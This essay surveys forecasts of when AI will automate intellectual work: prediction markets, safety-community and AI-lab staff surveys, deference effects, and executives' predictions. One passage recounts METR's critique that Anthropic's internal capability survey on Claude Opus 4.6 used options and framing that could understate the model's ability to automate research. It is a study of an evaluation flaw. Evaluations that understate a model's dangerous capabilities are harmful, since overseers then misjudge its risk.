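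The weak question's criteria are much easier to meet than replacing intellectual work would be. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to check a beam or write a report that a structural engineer would sign. But a very capable system might fail on details that have nothing to do with work. AI companies train on so much of the web that they could hardly show their models had seen fewer than ten SAT exams, and nobody has held the Loebner contest since 2019. This may be why the question was still open in 2026, even though AI was already proving new theorems.

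The date for the general question could fall before or after the year when AI can do most office work. The model car task is physical, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date until long after software can do the engineer's work. But the date could also come too early, because the exam questions and interview problems take minutes, while her projects take weeks and involve clients who change their minds. The criteria also don't mention cost.

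Some Manifold users think the harder criteria are still too easy. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that settles Metaculus' question won't seem general enough to the market's creator, though very few people had traded. *Forecasting AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, prefers a different Manifold definition, under which AGI "can theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can". It is the closest of these definitions to intellectual work, but it has no test, so traders have to guess how somebody will judge it.

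Manifold also had an expected year of 2036 for meeting the Metaculus criteria in about April 2026, a few years later than the Metaculus median. Part of the gap may be because Manifold's figure is an average rather than a median. There was also so little trading that one confident user could have moved the figure by years.

### Six years of changing dates

The dates for 2020 to 2023 come from The Decoder, and those for February and March 2026 come from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. The rest come from saved copies of the Metaculus site, some of which can be dated only roughly. Brackets show the middle half of the forecasts where a saved copy includes it.

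| When | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not yet open |
| 2022 | Oct 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 2023 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2031 |
| Probably 2024 | Oct 2027 (Dec 2025 to Mar 2032) | Jul 2032 |
| Dec 2024 | Oct 2026 (Sep 2025 to May 2029) | |
| Feb 2025 | | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 to Apr 2038) |
| Aug 2025 | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 to Jun 2030) | Jul 2032 (Nov 2027 to Dec 2041) |
| Autumn 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) |
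| Feb 2026 | | Apr 2033 |
| Mar 2026 | | Sep 2032 |
| About June 2026 | Jun 2028 (Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 to Jun 2041) |
| About July 2026 | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 to Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) |

The first forecast date on Metaculus's question about weakly general AI came from about 20 people. By 2023 the number of forecasters had grown to 747, and within roughly a year the forecast date for general AI had moved 25 years earlier. The Decoder attributes this shift to advances in language models, which is plausible, since the AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved thirteen years earlier over a similar period.

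Since then neither date has had a clear trend. The general date has stayed between 2030 and 2033, and for three years the weak date has stayed one to three years away. In 2023 the weak median was January 2026, which passed without the question being settled, though a single missed median proves little.

A forecast date can move later even if forecasters have not become more sceptical, because when an event fails to happen, the probability they gave to past dates has to move to future ones. At the end of 2024, a copy of Anthony's (2020) *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed a 25% chance by September 2025, 50% by October 2026 and 75% by May 2029. By September 2025, that first 25% had been ruled out. The new median should then have been the date at which the old curve reached 62.5% (25% plus half of the remaining 75%), or about January 2028. The actual median in autumn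 2025 was October 2027, which was a year later than before but slightly earlier than the passage of time alone would have made it.

The same calculation explains only part of the delay on the general question. The median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to July 2032 six months later. If forecasters had spread the first quarter of their probability evenly, the passing of those six months would account for a little over one year of the two-and-a-quarter-year delay.

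New participants could account for the rest. The number of forecasters on the general question rose from 1,499 to 1,741 between the two copies. If all 242 newcomers forecast after everyone else's last update, they would have had about 95% of the weight, so the date could have moved by two years even if no earlier forecaster changed their mind. LEAP was set up to avoid this problem.

The reasons users post are little help. In autumn 2025, the "key factor" with the most votes on the weak question was a Chinese war with Taiwan, followed by an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna. Reliable AI agents had one vote, and delays in connecting data centres to the grid had none.

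In mid-2026, the forecast date for general AI moved more than two years earlier in about a month, the largest jump since 2023. The middle half of the forecast narrowed from twelve years to eight and a half over the same period. AI systems were solving important open problems in mathematics that summer, which may have persuaded forecasters, but a burst of new forecasts from enthusiasts would produce the same shift.

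### General AI soon, and most office jobs still there

In about June 2026, Metaculus forecasters also gave a 6% chance that employment in American finance and professional services (a sector that includes law firms and structural engineers) would fall by more than 1% in any single month before 2030. This seems to contradict Metaculus's dates for general AI. A straight line between the 25% and 50% dates gives about a 30% chance of general AI before 2030.

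A forecaster can hold both views because the employment question describes a very sudden fall. If the two sectors lost 0.9% of their jobs every month for three years, more than a quarter of the jobs would disappear and the question would still resolve as "no". Patrick Molgaard, a forecaster employed by Metaculus, notes in Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* that the number of people who developed photographs for a living halved between 2010 and 2015, after digital cameras had made most of their work obsolete. Even that decline averaged only about 1.2% a month.

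The 6% also came from just 11 people. Metaculus' *Will employment in US knowledge-intensive sectors (NAICS 52 and 54) decline* (2025) showed a 50% chance when it had three forecasters.

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* has better-attended questions about gradual change. These were its median forecasts on 5 December 2026, compared with employment in 2025:

| Workers in the US | 2030 | 2035 | Middle half for 2035 | Forecasters for 2035 |
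|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | −7% | −10% | −32% to +5% | 61 |
| Financial specialists | −3% | −10% | −27% to +4% | 48 |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −1% | −5% | −19% to +8% | 53 |
| Engineers | +4% | +5% | −8% to +23% | 52 |
| All workers | −1% | −2% | −11% to +5% | 61 |

Users of Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as financial specialists* expect liability and regulation to slow automation, and junior roles to go first. On another of the hub's questions, the median forecast is that total employment will rise about 1% by 2035 if AI stops improving on benchmarks. Forecasters therefore attribute only about three percentage points of lost employment to further progress in AI.

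These modest losses are hard to reconcile with a third set of forecasts. Metaculus also asks what share of Americans will have a job five years after AGI, and the median answer in July 2026 was 39.7%, a third lower than today's share of about 60%. If AGI in that question means the same system as in the general AI question, forecasters gave it an even chance of existing by November 2030. Someone who believed both forecasts would have to give at least a quarter chance that employment will be a third lower by the end of 2035. Yet in the hub's forecast, there is only a quarter chance that employment will fall by more than 11%.

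Different people made the two forecasts, months apart, and only 28 answered the question about life after AGI. The site scores each question separately, so the crowd's answers to different questions need not be consistent. A reader who combines the AGI date from one page with the job losses from another may end up with a view that no forecaster holds.

### Who bothers to forecast

Metaculus has no response rate because it doesn't invite a defined group. People who think general AI is centuries away have little reason to spend time on the question, especially when the reward is only a point or two. The site lists effective altruism and AI among its main topics, and its users overlap with the AI safety community.

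The late end of the curve suggests that few forecasters are sceptics. In August 2025 the general forecast gave a 1.4% probability to dates after 2199. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave about 20% to HLMI arriving after 2110. HLMI is a harder event and the researchers answered earlier, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in outlook, but these probably don't explain all of it.

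Participation is also lower on less famous questions. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, an older analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the median AI question had 12 predictions a quarter of the way through its life, compared with 39 for other subjects. The two AGI questions have many forecasters, but Metaculus weights recent forecasts heavily, so fewer people influence the result than the totals suggest.

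### When the forecasters are AI systems

In 2026 AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench, according to Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with one of the companies involved. He compares the tournament results to exhibition matches because they weren't strict head-to-head contests.

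Such systems could in principle give a date for any definition of AI, including "able to do all desk work". Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes Autocast, a Metaculus tool that will now forecast almost any question. It is hard to know whether to believe the answer. Questions in the Metaculus Cup resolve within four months, so a forecaster can do well by finding the latest figures, working out how often similar things have happened, and adjusting a little. AI systems are very good at this because they can read hundreds of documents in minutes. A date for general AI depends more on whether present trends will continue for years, and no AI forecaster has existed long enough to have a track record on such long-range questions.

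*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives two AI systems' forecasts of whether the number of colds will be halved by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%. Both may be right, but systems built on similar language models that read the same news can also make the same mistake, so their agreement isn't a substitute for a track record.

Forecasts of AI progress are especially unreliable. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that the best human and AI forecasters have both kept underestimating it. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, that year. Some experts think forecasters go wrong by starting from past rates of change, which works well elsewhere but fails in a field that is speeding up. Others think forecasters made one large error that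 affected their answers to many related questions. According to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the forecaster raises all its estimates about AI without working out what would follow.

Researchers could test long-range forecasting skill without waiting decades if they had a capable model trained without any information about recent history. They could ask it to forecast from 1990 or 2010 and compare its answers with what happened. Companies already rerun their systems on snapshots of older data, but today's strongest models were trained on text that describes what happened afterward.

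## The AI safety community and the Bay Area

The AI safety community consists of researchers, policy staff, funders and writers who work to prevent AI catastrophes, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area. Few people choose this career unless they think very powerful AI could arrive in their lifetime. In February 2026, a group of the community's leaders gave AI an even chance of being able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2033.

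### What 59 safety leaders expected

These leaders were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on threats to human survival. The organisers surveyed attendees beforehand and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. Who was invited, who responded and who agreed to publication could each have changed the mix of opinions.

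The organisers defined AGI as AI that "can fully automate the vast majority (>90%) of roles in the 2025 economy". This definition applies the same test to each job as the AI Impacts question on full automation of labor (FAOL), but it leaves out the hardest tenth of jobs, while FAOL includes every occupation. If structural engineering is in that tenth, AGI could arrive before a machine can do the job.

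| | 25% chance of AGI | 50% chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 48 | 59 |
| Median year | 2030 | 2033 |
| Middle half of answers | 2028 to 2031 | 2031 to 2036 |
| Earliest and latest answer | 2026 and 2040 | 2027 and 2045 |

Of the respondents, 22% gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2030, and 73% gave it those odds by 2035. The 2033 date is the median of respondents' individual answers, whereas the AI Impacts surveys average respondents' probability curves and report the year when the average reaches 50%.

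Several respondents said they gave later dates because of physical jobs. One expected robots to be the limiting factor and would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. If the same shift applied to the whole group, its median for intellectual work would fall between 2030 and 2032.

Some members of the community objected to calling these people its leaders. They argued that the invitations favoured one cluster of opinion, centred on effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. One critic guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking on AI safety. The critics wanted better representation for groups such as academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An organiser accepted that the event selects for certain views but said attendees still disagreed widely.

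### The AI Futures Project's dates in 2026

The summit survey captures opinion in a single month. The best record of changes over time comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Its members now publish regular forecasts of when there will be an *automated coder*, meaning AI that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using for coding.

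These are their median dates, with the 10% and 90% dates in brackets where they published them:

| Forecast from | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Nov 2027 (Jan 2027, Apr 2030) | Jan 2030 (Jun 2027, Oct 2070) | Jan 2029 (Jan 2027, Jan 2050) |

The December forecast itself gave later dates than before. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that progress seemed "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", as quoted in The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*.

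Three months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's time horizons for software tasks were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, but he cut this to one year after using a new Anthropic model. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting even earlier dates, though those researchers have a commercial interest in the subject.

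In August they added two new ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But the same person chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed what they already believed. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which presents a rival model, points out that changing one input to the AI Futures model, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

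The biggest change came in November, after METR had studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

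All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group explicitly adopted that assumption only in August, so the 2026 dates aren't perfectly comparable.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz does not go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

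The forecasts also show how unsure an individual forecaster can be, which the summit survey could not. Lifland's 10% and 90% dates in August were 43 years apart, for a milestone easier than automating most jobs. The central dates of all 59 summit respondents fell within an 18-year range, but a group can agree closely on a central date while each member remains very unsure of it.

### Forecasters who move together

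FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how 13 prominent forecasters, including the AI Futures members, have changed their predicted dates since 2023. The others include Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts have influenced the AI safety community, and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting tools, also charts its own forecast and Metaculus's.

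The chart's definition is close to the ordinary sense of intellectual work: "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans." Its author concedes that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some forecasters. He included only people who had published at least two precise forecasts with a range of uncertainty, which excludes most famous people in AI.

Between 2023 and early 2025, most of these forecasters moved to earlier dates. During the rest of 2025 several moved later, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Everyone who published a new forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The chart's author finds this pattern suspicious, because a forecaster who expects to move earlier next time should move now.

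Forecasters would change their predictions together if they were all responding sensibly to the same news or if they were copying one another. They do read each other's work. The acknowledgments in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* list Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland among those who offered comments or discussion. The post gives Anthropic's prediction only about a 6% chance of coming true, so close contact doesn't always produce agreement.

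None of this measures opinion in the Bay Area as a whole. The summit's organisers chose people by their role in the field, and FutureSearch chose them by their published forecasts. Nobody appears to have surveyed a random sample of people who work on AI in the region, so claims about a "Bay Area consensus" rest on impressions. In a typical example, Khoja writes in *AI and Its Consequences* that "we" believe AI will surpass almost all human intellectual labour "in a handful of years". This may accurately describe his circle, but he doesn't say how many people "we" includes.

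Some people outside the Bay Area also expect early dates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. The survey had some connection to the safety community, however. According to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), it partnered on the project with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

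### How agreement can grow without new evidence

A community can come to expect AI to take over intellectual work soon even if none of its members change their minds. Suppose 1,000 people consider working on AI risk, and 200 of them expect AI to take over most intellectual work within ten years, while 800 expect it to take longer. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second join the field, it starts with 20 people who expect it within ten years and eight who don't. If half of the eight later leave for problems that seem more urgent to them, 20 of the remaining 24 people, or 83%, expect it within ten years, compared with 20% of the original 1,000.

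Those who stay then read the same few forecasts. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that almost everything the community believed about AI timelines came from about ten people. To find out, he asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whose views they relied on most, and 91 replied.

In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reports that the respondents most often named themselves and Cotra as the people whose views they relied on, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Clarke groups Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depend on similar assumptions, so these five people are not five independent sources. Few respondents relied on the AI Impacts surveys. The respondents were volunteers, and some may have named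 themselves because it sounds better than admitting they took their estimate from someone else.

People become overconfident when they count borrowed opinions as new evidence. Suppose a newcomer gives AI a 20% chance of taking over most intellectual work by 2035, or odds of 1 to 4. She reads a report that she thinks is twice as likely to appear if this will happen as if it won't, so her odds double to 1 to 2, or 33%. She then meets five colleagues who expect the takeover by 2035 because they read the same report. Their agreement should not change her odds, but if she doubles them for each colleague, she reaches 16 to 1, or 94%. The next newcomer will then count her 94% as another informed opinion.

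Asking colleagues for their reasons is of limited help. As a commenter under Clarke's post points out, members hear arguments from people who already found them convincing and who may not know the best objections. Another commenter describes the reverse problem, in which members may become more confident that AI is near when a critic the community distrusts says it is far away.

As a partial remedy, members of the community distinguish an *independent impression* from an *all-things-considered view*. The first is the date a person reaches by weighing the evidence and arguments herself. The second also takes into account what other people believe and how much she trusts them. An engineer whose own analysis points to 2045 might settle on 2038 after talking to friends who all say 2032. Using 2038 may be sensible when she plans her career, but if she gives that date in a survey her friends also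 answer, the survey counts their opinions twice.

Kokotajlo's August forecast shows how much this can matter. One of the group's simple models starts with *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 in August 2026 and thought an automated coder would correspond to 20. The excess over one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months, but he used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. With five months per doubling, the model gives May 2028, and with 3.5 it gives November 2027. Deference to two colleagues accounts for about half a year. (His published median comes from a fuller model.)

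Few forecasters explain how much their timelines rely on other people's views. On the Effective Altruism Forum page *Broad timelines*, one says that he usually states probabilities close to his independent view, so that others don't adopt opinions he took from someone else. When he takes other people's views into account, his median moves later and his range widens. In a comment under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then checked his own numbers and found that he was closer to Lifland. The summit's organisers asked respondents only for the year they "estimate", so the 59 answers probably mix independent views with ones adjusted for other people's opinions.

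### Fifty-nine people or two

Statisticians have a formula for how much a group's average loses when its members make the same mistakes. If *n* people are equally accurate and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, together they carry as much information as this number of independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula gives *n* when people's errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 1 when everyone makes the same error (ρ = 1). For 59 people and a correlation of 0.5, it gives 59 / (1 + 58 × 0.5) = 59 / 30, or about two.

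The result is so low because averaging can't remove shared errors. Suppose a typical member is wrong by ten years. If the errors were independent, the average of 59 people would typically be wrong by only 1.3 years. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be wrong by about seven years, the same as the average of two independent people, and inviting even a thousand members would hardly reduce that error.

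Nobody knows the real correlation, and 0.5 is only an illustration. At 0.1, the 59 leaders would count as nearly nine independent people. The formula also applies to large surveys of researchers. At 0.1, the 1,580 researchers in the latest AI Impacts round would count as about ten. The safety leaders' correlation is probably higher than the researchers' because the leaders know one another, read the same forecasters and chose the same cause.

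The narrow spread of their answers doesn't show whether their errors are highly correlated. If a mistaken assumption made everyone's date twenty years too early, the middle half of the answers would span just as few years as if the assumption were right. But people who have all read an excellent analysis will also give similar answers, and they may all be nearly correct.

### An early test with four groups

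Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same questions in 2012 and 2013, so differences in wording can't explain why one group gave earlier dates than the others. The dates are for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they define as covering most professions, not all.

| Group | Invited | Replied | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 2080 |
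| Attendees of two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 2075 |

Most AI researchers were not pursuing AGI at the time. People who attended conferences on it expected it eight to ten years sooner than other respondents did. They also gave a 90% chance that AI would far surpass humans within thirty years of reaching AGI, while the most cited researchers gave 50%.

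The AGI attendees were also more likely to reply, making up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of those who answered. The poll's headline date of 2040 matches theirs, although each of the other groups gave 2048 or later.

At least one strong sceptic refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents for an answer and got three replies. One gave a later date than their group's median, and two gave earlier dates. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected AI later, but three people are far too few to rule it out.

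Polls at earlier conferences differed even more. At a Dartmouth meeting in 2006 for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, about four fifths of 123 participants said machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Three years later, 21 attendees of an AGI conference gave AI an even chance of doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. The two polls used different questions, so the choice of group explains only part of the difference.

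### What insiders may know

The community's forecasts can still be right even if its members are a biased sample. Many of them have the advantage of thinking about AI progress full time, whereas few of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed had thought extensively about the timing. Selection can also reflect knowledge, because someone who studies the evidence, concludes that AI is coming soon and then changes career did not get that belief from her new colleagues.

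Some insiders also see AI systems before the public does. METR's November estimate relied on access to Anthropic's internal data, and the published version leaves out some of the most important findings. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the estimate, but the investigators also had evidence that outsiders lack. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that the report should have surprised nobody, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said much the same about their own progress.

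The strongest point in the community's favour is that some of its members moved to early dates before published researchers did. In early 2023 Kokotajlo expected AGI within about five to seven years, while the most recent AI Impacts survey at the time still put HLMI in 2060. Published researchers have since moved closer to the community's view, though that doesn't show that either group is right. The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later, which would be less likely if its members only repeated each other's enthusiasm. *AI 2027* was too fast, but not wildly so. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later put it at 75%.

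These advantages are greatest for AI that writes software and does AI research, the work insiders see every day. They know much less about the daily work of, for example, a structural engineer dealing with old buildings that don't match their drawings. Even in software, early access doesn't settle how fast AI is improving. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. In that data, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found that the pace of progress had doubled.

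## Staff and heads of AI companies

Employees of AI companies see new systems before the public does, but they also have a financial reason to believe that AI will soon do most work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is now a public company worth $1 trillion, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic asked its staff and the American public mostly the same questions about AI, and the staff expected far more from AI by 2030.

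### The same questions for staff and the public

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compare the answers of 1,334 Anthropic employees with those of 10,980 US adults:

| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% of working hours | 75% of working hours |
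| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| Say a task that suits AI takes them a quarter of the time or less with it | 26% | 59% |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

(The public figures on people's own work cover only those with jobs, and the figure on time saved covers only those who use AI at work.)

The researchers calculated the growth rates in the last row by entering each person's views on five topics, such as how fast AI will spread, into an economic model. At 17.1% a year, the American economy would double in about four and a half years. Park's Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that beliefs about time saved account for more of the gap in growth than any other topic.

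The polling company Morning Consult surveyed the public through an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Anthropic polled its own staff and didn't weight the results. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers. If 15% chose it on the Nobel question, the 39% in the table would be 33% of everyone asked. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the Nobel figure rose to 44%, but the implied growth rate hardly changed.

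The Nobel question was one of eight about when AI could do a task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any firm would use it. Staff and the public nearly agreed on what AI can do today. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study. But nine in ten staff expected this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of the public thought AI would never match a skilled professional, compared with at most 2% of staff.

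Anthropic's employees and the general public differ in how much of their own work they expect AI to take over, partly because their jobs differ. Anthropic's employees do most of their work on computers, have bigger budgets for AI tools than most workers and often try models before release. More of the general public work with their hands or serve customers, and IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes that people in trades, production and transport expected AI to take over the least.

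It is fairer to compare Anthropic's staff with Americans in computing, engineering and science, the group that includes the structural engineer. These workers expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work by 2030, and those who use AI regularly expected 40%. Type of job and regular use therefore explain at most 12 points of the 47-point gap between the public and Anthropic's staff. The other 35 points must have other causes, such as what the staff have seen at work, what they hear from one another or what they stand to gain.

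### Two forecasts of unemployment from one rule

Most staff expected American unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most US workers expected 8% or less. The rate was 4.2% when they were asked. Yet Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, by a similar amount.

People who reason the same way can forecast very different unemployment rates because they disagree about what AI will be able to do. Suppose, as an invented example, that everyone starts from 5% unemployment and adds one percentage point for every 10% of their own work that they expect AI to be able to do. The average US worker, who expects 28%, would forecast 7.8% unemployment, and the average Anthropic employee, who expects 75%, would forecast 12.5%.

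By contrast, the views on AI progress of economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey had almost no effect on their job forecasts. The economists may have given more thought to slow adoption and new kinds of work, while ordinary respondents extrapolated from their own jobs. Temperament could also produce the link, if people who are easily impressed or alarmed by AI give high answers to both questions. Anthropic could check by asking all respondents what unemployment would be if AI could do, for example, half of all work.

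In the same poll, 95% of Anthropic staff thought the company would employ more people within a year, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. A company whose sales are growing very fast can hand much of its work to AI and still need more people, but most employers aren't growing that fast.

### Could this model replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic also polls staff about models they already use. Its May 2025 documentation for Claude Opus 4 has a section on an "internal model use survey". The best-described of these polls concerned a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether that model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and reported that none of them thought it could.

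METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 respondents first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, though one of them never directly answered the question.

METR's main objection is that the lowest answer available was "<50% chance". An employee who put the chance at 45% and another who put it at zero would both have chosen it. Staff also read in the survey's introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether a higher danger level applied, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR asked for a larger sample, neutral wording and an option below 1%. It agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, but only because of other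 evidence.

These flaws would all make the model look weaker than it is. If staff had said that the model could replace a researcher, Anthropic would have had to treat it as more dangerous. Anthropic polled 18 people about the more capable Mythos Preview, and one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

An employee who has worked with a model for weeks is judging a system that exists, and Anthropic could check her answer within a month by giving the model a junior researcher's assignments. Her forecast for 2030 is more likely to be wrong because it also depends on models that nobody has built, and nobody can check it for years. Experience with a model doesn't guarantee an accurate judgment, however. After running experiments on programmers' productivity, METR doubts that people can judge well how AI affects their own work. The Opus 4.6 question was also partly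 a forecast, because it allowed three months for the software to improve.

In a survey launched in April, Anthropic (2026) asked roughly 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could do now and how much it would be able to do in twelve months. Of these users, 33% said AI could already do between 30% and 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60% to 90%, and 4% said their whole job. The Decoder's headline, *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, overstates this result, since about half of users put the share at 30% or more.

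Only 18% of AI users thought AI could already do more than 60% of their tasks, but over a third expected it to do most or nearly all of them within a year, according to The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most*. Users with at least 15 years' experience estimated the share of their tasks AI can already do at about ten points lower than people in their first year of work did. Either senior jobs are harder to automate or beginners overlook some of what a job involves. Anthropic can test the forecast in spring 2027 by asking the same people what AI can do then.

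### What company heads have predicted

The heads of AI companies often give dates, but they rarely give a definition precise enough to settle whether they were right. These are some of the best-known predictions, with their status in early December 2026:

- **Dario Amodei, Anthropic, October 2024.** In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. The year is nearly over, but "as early as" also allows for any later date.
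- **Amodei, March 2025.** At the Council on Foreign Relations, he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months and possibly almost all of it in twelve. He didn't specify whose code. Both dates have passed.
- **Amodei, May 2025.** He told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. The period ends in May 2030.
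- **Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, July 2025.** On Lex Fridman's podcast, he gave AGI about an even chance by 2030, meaning a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. That date is still ahead.
- **Sam Altman, OpenAI, October 2025.** He announced company goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. He published no test for either. The first date has passed.
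- **Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft, February 2026.** He told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers and accountants, within 12 to 18 months. That period runs out in August 2027.

Suleyman's prediction comes closest to describing what people usually mean by intellectual work, and is far earlier than any survey median for comparable work. He doesn't specify whether AI will be able to do the work or will actually be doing it, so if law firms still employ many lawyers in August 2027, he could say that the technology was ready but firms were slow to adopt it.

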